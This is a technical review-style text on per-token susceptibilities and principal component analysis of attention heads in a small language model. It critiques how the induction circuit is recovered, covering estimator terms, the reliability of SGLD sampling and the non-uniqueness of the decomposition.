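Averaging χ(x, y) over a probe dataset gives −Cov(φ, ΔL), the susceptibility to the whole dataset, because covariance is linear and the average of ℓ over the probe data is by definition the loss on that data. *Patterning* (2026) therefore describes the per-token values as a density from which one can build the response to any shift.

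Baker and colleagues checked this on the test model. For the dataset-level values they mixed 10% of probe data into the original data, so the average per-token value should be ten times the dataset-level one. Across all heads and datasets, the correlation was 0.958 and the line of best fit had a slope of 9.794. The two estimates used different sampling settings, so their agreement shows that sampling noise doesn't dominate the averages, but they could still share an error that this comparison can't detect.

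The per-token values can also explain why two heads respond differently to a dataset. On code from GitHub, head 0:1 has a clearly negative susceptibility and head 0:0 a slightly positive one:

| Head | Sum of positive values | Sum of negative values | Average over tokens, times 0.1 | Dataset-level value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0:0 | 171,561 | −145,342 | 0.016 | 0.01 to 0.02 |
| 0:1 | 139,458 | −205,255 | −0.040 | −0.06 to −0.05 |

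Most of the negative total comes from the space token, which makes up about 43,000 of the 163,000 tokens. Its average value is −1.49 for head 0:0 and −1.89 for head 0:1. This gap accounts for about 17,000 of the 60,000 difference between the two heads' negative totals.

A head's dataset-level value can be near zero even when its responses are large, because positive and negative values cancel. For head 0:0 on ordinary web text, the positive values add up to 128,026 and the negative ones to −130,095. The sign of a token's value can also depend on context. In scientific papers, the token "to" tends to have a positive value for 0:0 when it is an ordinary word and a negative one when it is part of a LaTeX command.

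### What the sign means

Baker and colleagues interpret a negative value as the head "expressing" the token, or helping to predict it, and a positive value as the head "suppressing" it. Suppose that four random changes to a head's weights give these losses (the numbers are invented):

| | Change 1 | Change 2 | Change 3 | Change 4 | Susceptibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in overall loss, K | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | |
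| Loss on token A | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | −0.0024 |
| Loss on token B | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 0.0014 |
| Loss on token C | 3.000 | 3.005 | 3.010 | 3.015 | 0.00006 |

For token A, the covariance between K and the token's loss is 0.0025. Subtracting the variance of K, 0.000125, gives the covariance with ℓ − L, and reversing the sign gives −0.0024. Changes that damage the head's contribution make A less likely, so the head seems to help predict A. The same changes make token B more likely, so the head seems to lower B's probability.

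Token C's loss rises with the overall loss, so the head helps to predict C. But C's loss rises only half as fast, which makes the susceptibility slightly positive. When Baker and colleagues explain the sign, they avoid this problem by using only −Cov(φ, ℓ), which is negative for C. They argue that the rest of the susceptibility is the same for every token and disappears when they standardize each column. But standardizing also subtracts the average of −Cov(φ, ℓ), so a positive standardized value means that the head helps with that token less than with the average token in the table, and the head may not be suppressing the token.

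A model with one weight shows what the susceptibility responds to. Put the minimum at w = 0, let the overall loss rise as w²/2 and the loss on some token as a·w²/2, and ignore the γ term. Then

χ = (1 − a) / (2(nβ)²).

The value is negative if the token's loss curves upwards more sharply than average. Adding any constant slope to the token's loss leaves the value unchanged, because the effects of steps to the left and right cancel. The added slope would change the result of a gradient-based method such as attribution patching.

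Elliott and Murfet show that, with many weights, the slope also contributes if the overall loss is lopsided, meaning it has a cubic term. They take the structured susceptibilities in the test model as direct evidence of such a term. The one-weight example suggests that this conclusion is too strong, since tokens with different curvatures get different susceptibilities even when the overall loss is an exact parabola.

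### The estimator and its cost

To sample the localized posterior, Baker and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent with added noise. Its usual update, as Ji and colleagues write it, is

w ← w − (ε/2)[nβ ∇L(w) + γ(w − w*)] + √ε ξ,

where ε is the step size, ∇L is the gradient of the loss on a small batch of texts, and ξ is fresh Gaussian noise. To sample the variations of one head, one applies the update to that head's weights and leaves the rest alone.

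Let w₁, …, w_r be draws in which only the head's weights vary, and w′₁, …, w′_r draws in which all weights vary. With f = ℓ − L, the estimate for one token and one head is

χ̂ = −(1/r) Σ K(w_t) f(w_t) + [(1/r) Σ K(w_t)] · [(1/r) Σ f(w′_t)].

The settings for the test model were as follows:

| | Per-token values | Dataset-level values |
|---|---|---|
| Draws per chain | 100 | 200 |
| Chains | 4 | 4 |
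| Batch size | 16 | 64 |
| Step size ε | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| nβ and γ | 30 and 300 | 30 and 300 |
| Models | Four seeds, end of training | 29 checkpoints during training |
| Computation | 16 A100 GPUs for 50 hours each | 10 A100 GPUs for about 20 hours each |

Measuring the per-token susceptibilities took 800 GPU-hours across all seeds. Each seed took 200, more than thirty times the roughly six GPU-hours needed to train the model. Each head needs its own samples, and for every draw the model must compute the loss on about 160,000 tokens from each dataset.

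The definition uses the loss over the whole data distribution, but the estimator can only use a finite sample of it. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) likewise defines susceptibilities with the population posterior and estimates them with the empirical one. In *Linear Response Estimators for Singular Statistical Models* (2026), Elliott and Murfet prove that their estimators converge to the right value as the data grows. Even with plenty of data, however, an inaccurate sampler could still give a wrong estimate.

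*Towards Spectroscopy* defines the per-token susceptibility by the same covariance but samples with a preconditioned version of SGLD, which rescales the steps. Its values may therefore not be comparable in size to those from the test model.

### A term that all heads share

The last part of the estimator multiplies an average over one head's weights by an average over all weights. This may look like a mistake, but it follows from the Dirac delta. For any function g, averaging δ(u − u*)g(w) over all weights gives κ⟨g⟩₁, where κ is the probability density of the other weights at their trained values. The covariance formula then becomes

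χ = −κ(⟨K f⟩₁ − ⟨K⟩₁⟨f⟩).

The estimator is the same expression without κ. Since κ is constant for each head, standardization would remove it anyway. Elliott and Murfet use the same definition and say that researchers estimate a "renormalized" susceptibility in practice, which is presumably the version without κ.

The following derivation goes beyond what Baker and colleagues report. Adding and subtracting ⟨K⟩₁⟨f⟩₁ splits the estimate into two parts:

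χ̂ = −Cov₁(K, f) + ⟨K⟩₁(⟨f⟩ − ⟨f⟩₁).

The first part is the covariance within one head, and the rule about signs applies to it. The second contains the product ⟨K⟩₁⟨f⟩, where ⟨f⟩ has one value per token and ⟨K⟩₁ has one value per head. The product therefore adds the same list of numbers to every head's column, multiplied by a factor that depends on the head. The value of f at the trained weights cancels inside the bracket, so both averages of f can be measured as changes from that value.

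Suppose ⟨f⟩ changes by 0.5, −0.2 and −0.3 for three tokens. A head with ⟨K⟩₁ = 0.02 gets contributions of 0.010, −0.004 and −0.006, and a head with ⟨K⟩₁ = 0.04 gets twice as much. The two heads' contributions are perfectly correlated, so they could add to a principal component with similar loadings on all heads, even if the heads had nothing else in common.

The shared term could easily be large. If all weights fluctuate by similar amounts, draws that vary all 3.4 million of the model's weights lie about ten times as far from w* as draws that vary only one head's roughly 33,000 weights. The average of f should then change much more when all the weights vary than when only one head's do.

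The values for the space token also suggest that the term matters. A covariance can't be larger in magnitude than the product of the two standard deviations. If the loss is roughly bowl-shaped in the head's weights, K has a mean of λ/nβ and a standard deviation of √λ/nβ. Suppose that varying one head raises the loss by 1.0 on average, which would be a large increase. Then λ is 30 and K has a standard deviation of 0.18. For the within-head covariance to produce the average of −1.49 for head 0:0, f would need a standard deviation of at least 8.2, which is nearly the loss from guessing uniformly over the whole vocabulary. A difference of only about 1.5 between ⟨f⟩ and ⟨f⟩₁ would be enough for the second part of the estimate to produce the same average. This rough calculation suggests that most of the space token's value comes from the second part.

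If so, positive values may not indicate suppression. In the shared term, a positive value means that the token's loss rises more than average when all the model's weights vary. This variation can raise the loss most on tokens that the model predicts confidently, so those tokens might get positive values for every head even if no head suppresses them.

*Towards Spectroscopy* reduces the problem by standardizing the columns and then subtracting each row's mean, which it describes as equivalent to removing the first principal component. This removes the shared term completely only if it has the same scale factor in every standardized column. A more direct check, which would need no new samples, would be to replace ⟨f⟩ with ⟨f⟩₁, leaving only the within-head covariance, and see how much of the shared component remains.

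### Can the sampler be trusted?

Baker and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is the quality of the sampling. Successive draws are correlated, and running several chains only partly helps. They also say the effect of the SGLD settings on the estimates "remains poorly understood".

The settings give a rough idea of how serious the first problem is. In the usual form of SGLD, each step pulls a weight back towards its trained value by a fraction εγ/2 of the distance, which is 0.15 here, so successive steps have a correlation of 0.85 in directions where the loss is nearly flat. If every step counts as a draw, 100 draws from one chain estimate an average about as precisely as eight independent draws would, and four chains about as precisely as 32. In directions where the loss is steep, the draws become independent sooner.

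A more serious problem is that the sampler may move too far from the starting weights. Ji and colleagues tested SGLD on Pythia-1B, using the loss on closing brackets. They sampled five individual components and the full model at four points in training, with two chains each. A chain passed if the model's predictions hardly changed and no group of weights moved by more than half its typical size. With standard settings, weights ended about three or seven times their typical size from where they started, depending on the step size, and none of the 48 chains passed.

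Stronger localization kept the chains close, but Ji and colleagues calculate that γ would have to be about 700,000, compared with the standard 100. The loss would then have almost no influence on the draws, which would reflect only the Gaussian term that holds them near w*. With standard settings, the chains often reached weights with a lower loss than the trained ones, which made the estimated learning coefficient negative in at least 21 of the 24 cases.

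These tests concern learning coefficients, but a susceptibility uses the same kind of draws and the same rise in loss K, so susceptibilities could have the same problem. The negative coefficients are less worrying, because Ji and colleagues sampled with the loss on a small set of artificial bracket strings, and a model trained on general text is unlikely to be at a minimum of that loss. Baker and colleagues use the training data, so w* should be much closer to a minimum.

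The large movements are harder to dismiss, because they come almost entirely from the added noise. With the smaller of the two standard step sizes, the noise moved each weight in Pythia-1B by about 0.04, roughly three times the size of a typical weight. The corresponding movement in the test model is up to about 0.058. This may or may not be several times the size of a typical weight in that model, since narrower models often start training with larger weights. Comparing the movement with the test model's typical weight size would be easy and would show whether the problem affects the original results.

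One defence of the method is that the covariance formula gives the exact derivative for whatever distribution one samples, so the fluctuations needn't be small. The estimates may also contain useful information when the draws are far from w*. In Pythia-1B, they rose and fell over training along with how well one could read the distance to the last unmatched bracket from the model's activations. After Ji and colleagues controlled for overall loss, weight size and training step, the typical correlation was still 0.46, although changes between neighbouring checkpoints were almost unrelated. But if the draws are mostly models that predict badly, their covariances describe how a damaged model responds to the data, and zero ablation raises a similar worry.

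## From a table of susceptibilities to groups of heads

Sampling produces one number for each head and token. To turn these numbers into groups of heads, Baker and colleagues use ordinary principal component analysis, which takes very little computation compared with the sampling. Deciding what the resulting components mean is harder.

### The procedure

1. Take 13 collections of text, such as code, patents, legal opinions, emails and mathematics problems. Draw 20,000 tokens at random from each, with their contexts.
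2. Estimate every head's susceptibility to each of these tokens. Put the values in a table X with 260,000 rows, one per token, and one column per head.
3. Standardize each column.
4. Compute the singular value decomposition X = UΣVᵀ. The columns of U and V are orthogonal and have length one, and Σ is a diagonal matrix of singular values.
5. Read the head groups from V, whose columns are the loadings. Heads with large loadings of the same sign form a candidate group.
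6. Read the data patterns from UΣ, whose columns are the scores. Take the tokens with the most extreme positive and negative scores and count how many follow each pattern on a list.

Step 4 is equivalent to finding the eigenvectors of the covariance table. If X has n rows, that table is XᵀX/(n − 1), so the columns of V are its eigenvectors, and a singular value σ corresponds to the eigenvalue σ²/(n − 1). Baker and colleagues analysed the two layers separately, with eight columns each. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang and colleagues put all sixteen heads in one table.

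Standardizing has two effects. First, subtracting the column means changes the reference point from the training data to an equal blend of the 13 collections. A head's susceptibilities average zero over the training data by definition, because the overall loss is the average of the per-token losses. But the training data doesn't weight the collections equally, and web text alone makes up about 18% of the Pile. Second, dividing by the standard deviation gives a head whose values are mostly noise as much weight as any other.

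The six patterns in step 6 are the start, middle and end of a word, spacing, closing brackets, and induction patterns. A repeated pair of tokens counts as an induction pattern only if the second token follows the first at most 5% of the time in general text, and very common tokens such as "the" don't count. The counts have to be compared with those for the whole table. If 30% of the extreme tokens are word starts, that is no evidence that the group responds to word starts if 30% of all tokens are word starts too. The procedure needs no task, but this way of describing what a group responds to only covers patterns that somebody has already listed. To recognize any other pattern, researchers have to read the extreme tokens themselves.

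### The factorization behind the method

Baker and colleagues justify the procedure by showing that the table is a product of two others, X = CP. C records how strongly each shift in the data involves each pattern, and P records how strongly each head responds to each pattern. Nobody can measure C and P directly, but decomposing X might reveal something about them.

"Pattern" here means a mode, as defined by Chen and Murfet (2025) in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*. They treat the probabilities q(y | x) of real text as a table with a column for each context x and a row for each possible next token y. The singular value decomposition of this table gives the modes, each of which links a weighted set of contexts to a weighted set of continuations.

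*Towards Spectroscopy* works through a small example with three equally common contexts that end in a full stop. A capitalized word always follows the first, a new line always follows the second, and either can follow the third, which is ambiguous. If the two continuations are equally likely in the ambiguous context, there are two modes. A uniform mode gives equal weight to both continuations and to all three contexts. A contrast mode sets the capitalized word against the new line and gives the ambiguous context no weight. Most people would probably describe the patterns as "capital letter after a full stop" and "new line after a full stop". The modes correspond to the average of these two patterns and the difference between them, so even recovering the modes perfectly might not give the patterns people would name.

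Factoring a table with one row per token takes three steps. Let m be a pairing of a context pattern with a continuation pattern, and let φⱼ be the observable for head j.

1. The loss on token y in context x is a weighted sum, ℓ(w) = Σₘ sₘ(x, y) Φₘ(w). The weights sₘ depend only on the data, and Φₘ is the component of the model's losses along m.
2. Covariance is linear, so −Cov(φⱼ, ℓ) = Σₘ sₘ(x, y) · [−Cov(φⱼ, Φₘ)].
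3. The weights sₘ(x, y) are the entries of C, and the covariances in square brackets are the entries of P. Standardizing removes the rest of the susceptibility, Cov(φⱼ, L).

Baker and colleagues derived their version for whole datasets. It requires a shift that changes which tokens follow a context without changing how common the contexts are, but a shift towards computer code changes both. The per-token version from *Towards Spectroscopy* avoids this restriction, but it defines modes for contexts of one fixed length, while the table mixes contexts of different lengths, up to 1,023 tokens.

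The factorization X = CP holds whatever the model has learned, which limits how informative it is. Its first step works for any complete set of building blocks, even an arbitrary one. With a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens, contexts of a single token already give 25 million pairings m, but a table with sixteen columns has at most sixteen components. According to *Towards Spectroscopy*, the decomposition is useful when each token involves only a few modes. For a few components to stand out, the heads must also respond strongly to only a few modes. Both conditions are empirical claims about the text and the model that the algebra doesn't establish.

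Even if only two or three patterns matter, X doesn't determine C and P. For any invertible matrix R,

CP = (CR)(R⁻¹P),

so one can mix the patterns in P, undo the mixing in C, and get the same table. Singular value decomposition picks a solution with orthogonal loadings and uncorrelated scores, but the real patterns need not have either property. Baker and colleagues accordingly say only that the decomposition may recover linear combinations of the modes, or a coarse-grained version of them.

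### Four heads in two pairs

The earlier example of four imaginary heads stopped at PC2. In a similar example with all four components worked out, A1 and A2 form one pair and B1 and B2 the other, and the correlations are

| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| A2 | 0.96 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| B1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.96 |
| B2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 1 |

Multiplying this table by each set of loadings below returns the same loadings times a constant, which is the eigenvalue.

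| Component | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 | Eigenvalue | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 + 0.96 + 0.90 + 0.90 = 3.76 | 94% |
| PC2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 + 0.96 − 0.90 − 0.90 = 0.16 | 4% |
| PC3 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 | 1 − 0.96 = 0.04 | 1% |
| PC4 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 1 − 0.96 = 0.04 | 1% |

PC1 is again uniform, and PC2 again separates the pairs. But PC3 and PC4 have the same eigenvalue, so their loadings are arbitrary. The loadings (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) and (0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5) would be equally valid, and the first set groups A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, which the correlations don't support. In real data, noise would break the tie, and the software would still print specific loadings. Researchers should therefore be wary of interpreting individual components whose eigenvalues are close together.

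The scores need care too. Here are two tokens with their standardized susceptibilities:

| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 | PC1 score | PC2 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Token 2 | −0.6 | −0.7 | −1.1 | −1.2 | −1.8 | 0.5 |

All four heads have positive values on token 1 and negative values on token 2, yet the two tokens have the same PC2 score. PC2 measures how much higher the values for A1 and A2 are than those for B1 and B2, whatever their signs.

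### Why PC2 always sets some heads against others

The mixed signs in PC2 follow from the fact that the loadings of any two components are orthogonal. If a₁, a₂, … are the loadings of PC1 and b₁, b₂, … those of PC2, then

a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … = 0.

PC2 is orthogonal to PC1, so when PC1 is uniform, the loadings of PC2 must sum to zero. PC2 must contain both signs even if PC1 is only roughly uniform. If every pair of columns is positively correlated, all the loadings of PC1 have the same sign by the Perron–Frobenius theorem, and those of PC2 must then be mixed. Eight heads can be split into two groups in 127 ways, so which heads end up together may still be informative.

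Nor do opposite signs show that two groups of heads respond to anything in opposite ways. Suppose that several patterns vary independently across tokens, each with variance one, and that every head also has noise of its own with variance 0.04. Three quite different sets of responses then produce the correlations in the example (the responses are rounded):

| Patterns in the data | Response of A1 and A2 | Response of B1 and B2 |
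|---|---|---|
| Two patterns, P and Q | 0.80 to P, 0.56 to Q | 0.56 to P, 0.80 to Q |
| A shared pattern and one for each pair | 0.95 to the shared one, 0.24 to their own | 0.95 to the shared one, 0.24 to their own |
| A shared pattern and a divisive one | 0.96 to the shared one, 0.17 to the divisive one | 0.96 to the shared one, −0.17 to the divisive one |

For example, the correlation between P and Q across pairs is 0.80 × 0.56 + 0.56 × 0.80, or about 0.90. The pairs respond in opposite directions only with the divisive pattern. Since the correlations are the same in all three cases, principal component analysis gives the same loadings and can't distinguish them. This is also an example of mixing, because PC1 and PC2 are proportional to the sum and the difference of the responses to P and Q.

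The values before standardization are more informative. *Patterning* reports that in the test model, the average raw susceptibilities to induction patterns are positive for all heads and differ only in size. Yet the paper describes the induction circuit as promoting the repeated token while the other heads suppress it. If positive values meant suppression, the induction heads would be suppressing the token too, which is the opposite of what they are known to do. The signs in PC2 therefore only weakly support that description.

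### What the procedure assumes

Linear response means that the effect of a change in the data is proportional to its size, and that the effects of separate changes add up. This is exact for infinitely small changes, so the factorization doesn't depend on any further approximation. The assumption matters when researchers use a component to predict the effect of a real change. If a head's expected loss changes by −0.2h + h², its derivative at zero is −0.2, so the linear prediction for a shift of h = 0.3 is that the loss falls by 0.06, but it rises by 0.03. *Patterning* describes a possible case of this in transformers that classify strings of brackets. The researchers added examples that they expected to raise the learning coefficient of one learned algorithm, but it fell. They suggest that the change may have been too large for the linear approximation. One could check for this by also estimating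 the response at shifted distributions, a generalization that *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) uses.

The components are also orthogonal by construction, whereas the responses to two real patterns may be very similar. The responses to P and Q above have a cosine similarity of 0.94, so principal component analysis can't return them as separate components. The same problem arises when a head takes part in two circuits. Methods such as dictionary learning don't require orthogonality, and *Towards Spectroscopy* suggests that dictionary learning on susceptibilities may be necessary to recover more structure in larger models.

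Using one column per head assumes that heads are the right units. If a head has two jobs, its column blends them, and the head may fall between two groups. The embedding table, which converts tokens into vectors, has no column, so its role in a computation isn't represented, although Wang and colleagues note that researchers could measure susceptibilities for it too. Each observable varies one head while holding the others fixed, so if two heads matter only when both change, no entry in the susceptibility table isolates their interaction.

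The probe data must contain the pattern often enough for it to affect the leading components. If a pattern occurs in a share p of the rows and shifts a standardized column by d, it accounts for about p(1 − p)d² of the column's variance, which is one. With a shift of two standard deviations, a pattern in a tenth of the rows accounts for 0.36, but a pattern in one row per thousand accounts for only 0.004. The mix of texts therefore affects which components explain the most variance. If each row is a whole dataset, the datasets must also differ from the training data, because the response to a dataset identical to the training data is zero. Baker and colleagues found that ordinary web text, a large part of the Pile, barely separated the heads.

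Some patterns may be missing even if the probe data contain them. Chen and Murfet show that, under certain assumptions, estimates of the local learning coefficient are insensitive to modes below a threshold that depends on the data. They call the inverse temperature a "resolution dial". Susceptibilities come from the same kind of sampling and may miss small modes for the same reason, though the result doesn't cover them directly.

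Reading one group from each component is safe only in simple cases. With six heads in three pairs and the same correlations as before, PC1 is uniform with eigenvalue 5.56, and the next two components both have eigenvalue 0.16. PC2 could set the first pair against the second, with zero loadings on the third, while PC3 sets the third pair against the other two. Because their eigenvalues are equal, any rotation of these two components is equally valid. The correlations still show three clear pairs, but someone reading the components one at a time could easily miss them.

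Finally, principal component analysis can miss structure that accounts for little of the variance. In the test model, Wang and colleagues used UMAP, a nonlinear method for drawing high-dimensional data, and found a distinct group of tokens in long runs of spaces that was not visible in the first three principal components. Baker and colleagues don't expect principal component analysis to be enough for larger models. Large variance also need not reflect learned structure. In Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters, *Towards Spectroscopy* reports that PC1 explained 71% of the variance with the usual sampling, and 87% when the draws were pure Gaussian noise around the trained weights, so that the loss had no influence on which weights were sampled.

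### The comparison with gene modules

Biologists apply "guilt-by-association" logic by exposing cells to different conditions and measuring the activity of thousands of genes. They call a group of genes with highly correlated activity a module. Wang and colleagues compare a token in its context to a condition, a head to a gene, and a susceptibility to a gene's activity.

Biologists often find modules by clustering the correlations directly instead of reading signs from principal components. A common method, weighted co-expression analysis, first raises each correlation to a power to widen the gaps between strong and weak correlations. With a power of 12, the correlations in the four-head example become 0.61 within a pair and 0.28 across pairs, which clearly separates the two pairs without setting one against the other. Researchers could apply this method to the table of susceptibilities without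 any new sampling, and it would also handle the example with three pairs.

Gene studies often have far more genes than samples, whereas the test model's table has 260,000 rows and sixteen columns. With so many rows, the choice of tokens should add little noise to the correlations. But every value in a column depends on the same few hundred draws of the weights, so an error from the sampler can affect all the rows, and adding more tokens won't average it out.

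The groups of heads are also much smaller than gene modules. Biologists can check whether a module of several hundred genes contains more genes with a known function than chance would predict. The first seed of the test model has only two induction heads, too few for such a check to have much power within a single model. Biologists also switch genes off to test whether correlated genes work together. The equivalent for attention heads is ablation. Wang and colleagues expect the two approaches to be complementary, with researchers using structural inference to choose where to look and more mechanistic analysis to work out what is there.

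## What the components show in a small language model

Baker and colleagues applied the procedure to the first seed of the test model, once to the eight heads of layer 0 and once to the eight heads of layer 1. The components explain these shares of the variance:

| | Layer 0 | Layer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| PC1 | 95.34% | 99.14% |
| PC2 | 1.83% | 0.39% |
| PC3 | 0.73% | 0.11% |
| The other five together | 2.10% | 0.36% |
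| PC2 as a share of what PC1 leaves over | 39% | 45% |

PC1 explains 95.34% of the variance in layer 0 and 99.14% in layer 1. With equal loadings on all heads, these figures imply an average correlation between two heads' columns of about 0.95 in layer 0 and 0.99 in layer 1, so one head's response to a token nearly determines the responses of the other heads in its layer. Any differences between the heads, including any trace of a circuit, must be in the remaining 4.66% and 0.86%. PC2 explains a large part of this remainder, compared with the 14% that each of the seven remaining components would explain if they were equally important.

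### Sorting the tokens into patterns

To find out what a component responds to, the researchers look at the tokens with the most extreme scores. Wang and colleagues describe the count: they sort the tokens with negative scores by magnitude, take the top 1%, and work out what percentage of them follows each pattern. They do the same for the positive scores. If about half of the 260,000 tokens fall on each side, each count covers about 1,300 tokens. The main analysis uses six patterns:

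| Pattern | Which tokens count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Word start | A space followed by letters | " The" |
| Word end | Letters only, with a space, bracket or formatting token coming next | "inate" in "eliminate" |
| Word part | Letters only, but not a word end | "vel" in "wavelength" |
| Spacing | Only spaces, line breaks, tabs and the like | A line break |
| Right delimiter | A closing bracket, alone or joined to other characters | ");" |
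| Induction pattern | The second token of an uncommon pair that has already occurred in the text | "Art" in a second "Prior Art" |

Three further categories cover opening brackets, numbers, and formatting tokens such as full stops. A token can belong to more than one category, so the percentages can add up to more than 100. Baker and colleagues write that word parts and induction patterns never overlap, but the definitions don't guarantee this. If a text repeats a long chemical name that the tokenizer splits into pieces, a piece from the middle of the second occurrence fits both definitions. Their program may have a further rule that prevents this overlap.

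The categories are rough in other ways too. Whether a token is a word end depends on what follows it, which the model can't know when it predicts the token, so a component can at most respond to tokens that usually end words. Most of the other categories ignore context, although a head's response may depend on it. For example, both a slash in a web address and a slash between two alternatives, as in "saving/committing", count as formatting tokens, but on posts from Hacker News, head 1:7 tends to have positive susceptibilities to the first and negative ones to the second.

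The 5% limit on how often the second token of an induction pattern may follow the first is also less strict than it may seem. If the first token occurs 50 times in a text and the second follows it 4% of the time, the pair would appear twice on average by chance, and the second occurrence would count as an induction pattern. This may partly explain why induction patterns are so frequent, making up between 10% and 20% of all tokens, depending on the collection of text.

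A component can seem to respond to a pattern merely because its extreme tokens come from a collection of text in which that pattern is common. The single-space token makes up about 26% of the tokens in computer code, 20% in legal opinions and 10% in Hacker News posts. If a component's extreme tokens all came from code, many of them would be spaces even if the component had nothing to do with spacing. Comparing the extreme tokens with other tokens from the same collection would avoid this problem.

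### PC1 and word boundaries

PC1 has nearly equal loadings on all heads, and its scores follow word boundaries. In the lists of tokens with the largest susceptibilities, which give an idea of PC1's two ends, the negative tokens are spaces and common short words such as "is", "of" and "be". The positive tokens are pieces that finish a mostly complete word, such as "ength" in "wavelength" or "nces" in "differences". The same tokens recur across heads. In scientific papers, the end of "wavelength" is one of the three positive examples listed for each of heads 0:2, 1:4 and 1:7.

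Wang and colleagues describe the negative end of PC1 as tokens that the whole model expresses and the positive end as tokens that it suppresses. But it is hard to see why nearly every head would suppress the correct ending of "wavelength". The term that all heads share in the estimator could produce the same pattern without any suppression. When all the weights vary at random, the damaged model can probably still predict a space or a common word because these are frequent, but it is much more likely to lose the ability to complete "wavel".

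Baker and colleagues found that the susceptibilities of head 0:0 correlate very little with the trained model's loss on each token. This is evidence against the idea that PC1 just measures how predictable a token is. It doesn't rule out the explanation above, which depends on how much the loss rises when the weights change, not on the loss before the change.

### PC2 and the induction circuit

In layer 0, PC2 has positive loadings on the previous-token heads 0:1 and 0:4 and the current-token head 0:5. In layer 1, it has positive loadings on the induction heads 1:6 and 1:7. All the other heads have negative loadings. In both layers, word endings are at the positive end of the scores and induction patterns are at the negative end. The main result is that the signs of the PC2 loadings, found without a task or any ablation, pick out the heads that earlier work had assigned to the induction circuit.

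Some heads must have positive loadings and others negative ones, as explained above, so the evidence is in which heads are grouped together. There are 56 ways to choose three heads out of eight and 28 ways to choose two out of eight, so a random choice of this size would pick exactly these five heads once in 1,568 times. However, ablation had not settled what head 0:5 does, and Wang and colleagues define the induction circuit to include it. If only the four heads with well-established roles have to be in the right groups, the chance is about one in 261, which is still unlikely to be luck.

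The three heads in layer 0 all attend mostly to the current or the previous position. Even if chance doesn't explain why PC2 separates them from the others, this shared pattern might, whether or not they feed the induction heads.

The data patterns also contain a possible confound. Wang and colleagues observe that function words such as "the", "to" and "and" lie opposite the induction patterns, which are more often content words. Because the definition of an induction pattern excludes these function words, a component that only separated content words from function words would also seem to respond to induction patterns.

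An example in *Patterning* helps to rule this out. It colours the tokens of a biology abstract by their scores on PC2, here computed from all sixteen heads together. Rare terms such as "cytosolic phospholipase" have the most negative scores, but only from their second appearance on. The spelling is the same each time, so the difference must come from the context, probably from the repetition. This is only one text, but researchers could compare first and later occurrences across the whole table, which would be more convincing than the category counts.

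### A component with less than 2% of the variance

PC2 explains 1.83% of the variance in layer 0 and 0.39% in layer 1. If the loadings were equal among the circuit heads and equal among the other heads, the score on PC2 would be proportional to the gap between the two groups' average standardized values. The explained variance implies that this gap would typically be about 0.28 standard deviations of a single head's values in layer 0 and 0.14 in layer 1. The circuit therefore appears as a slight difference between heads that otherwise respond almost identically.

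A difference this small could still be real. The components changed very little when Baker and colleagues repeated the analysis ten times, each time with a new set of 20,000 tokens from each collection. But these repeats presumably used the same sampled weights, so they don't test for errors in sampling the weights. If a few unusual draws damaged one head's handling of repeated text, that head's values would shift on thousands of induction patterns at once. Running the sampler again with new noise would show how much of the gap is reproducible. The match with the known heads recurs in the other seeds, so PC2 is unlikely to be mostly an error of this kind.

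### Two components joined by hand

The analysis finds three heads in one table and two in another, and nothing in the calculation connects them into one group of five. Baker and colleagues join the two components because both contrast word endings with induction patterns. The positive loadings on both groups aren't further evidence for this, because a component's overall sign is arbitrary. Flipping that sign doesn't change which heads have loadings of the opposite sign to the scores of induction patterns, and the two layers match in this respect.

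Similar percentages in a few broad categories are a fairly weak reason for joining two components. If both tables contain the same tokens in the same order, one could correlate the two columns of PC2 scores. A high correlation would show that the same tokens drive both components, but not that 0:1 and 0:4 pass information to 1:6 and 1:7, which is what makes these heads a circuit. That requires evidence from the weights or from interventions such as path patching. Putting all sixteen heads in one table also avoids joining the components by hand, but the loadings then follow a less simple pattern.

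### What "expresses" and "suppresses" mean here

Baker and colleagues interpret PC2 as the induction circuit expressing induction patterns while the other heads suppress them. But the raw averages for induction patterns in *Patterning* are positive for every head, so "express" and "suppress" make sense only relative to each head's own average.

For PC2, even that isn't quite enough. Here is an invented token from a repeated sequence, with typical values for the two kinds of heads in layer 1:

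| | Two induction heads | Six multigram heads |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Standard deviation | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Value on this token | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Standardized value | 0.8 | 1.1 |

All the standardized values are positive, so by the sign rule every head suppresses the token. But if the loadings were equal within each group, the PC2 score would be about −0.37, roughly twice the component's standard deviation. This score reflects only that the induction heads have lower values than the others.

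Something like this happens in the model. On patent texts, Baker and colleagues compared the distribution of each head's susceptibilities over all tokens with the distribution over induction patterns alone. The values for induction patterns were clearly higher for the multigram heads in layer 1, and also higher for head 1:6, though by less. Relative to its own average on patents, 1:6 would therefore count as suppressing the repeated sequences it is known to continue. It is on the "expressing" side of PC2 because the multigram heads shift further.

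The researchers also tested whether the signs of the susceptibilities agree with a more direct measure of how a head affects a token's probability. They multiplied each head's output matrix by the matrix that converts vectors into predictions, which gives the head's possible direct effects on every token. They compared the average effect on a token with the head's average susceptibility to it. The relation was very weak for every head, and the slopes had inconsistent signs. This was a fairly poor test for induction heads, because which token an induction head promotes depends on where it attends, and averaging over all possible outputs loses this information. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that a positive susceptibility means the head lowers the token's probability.

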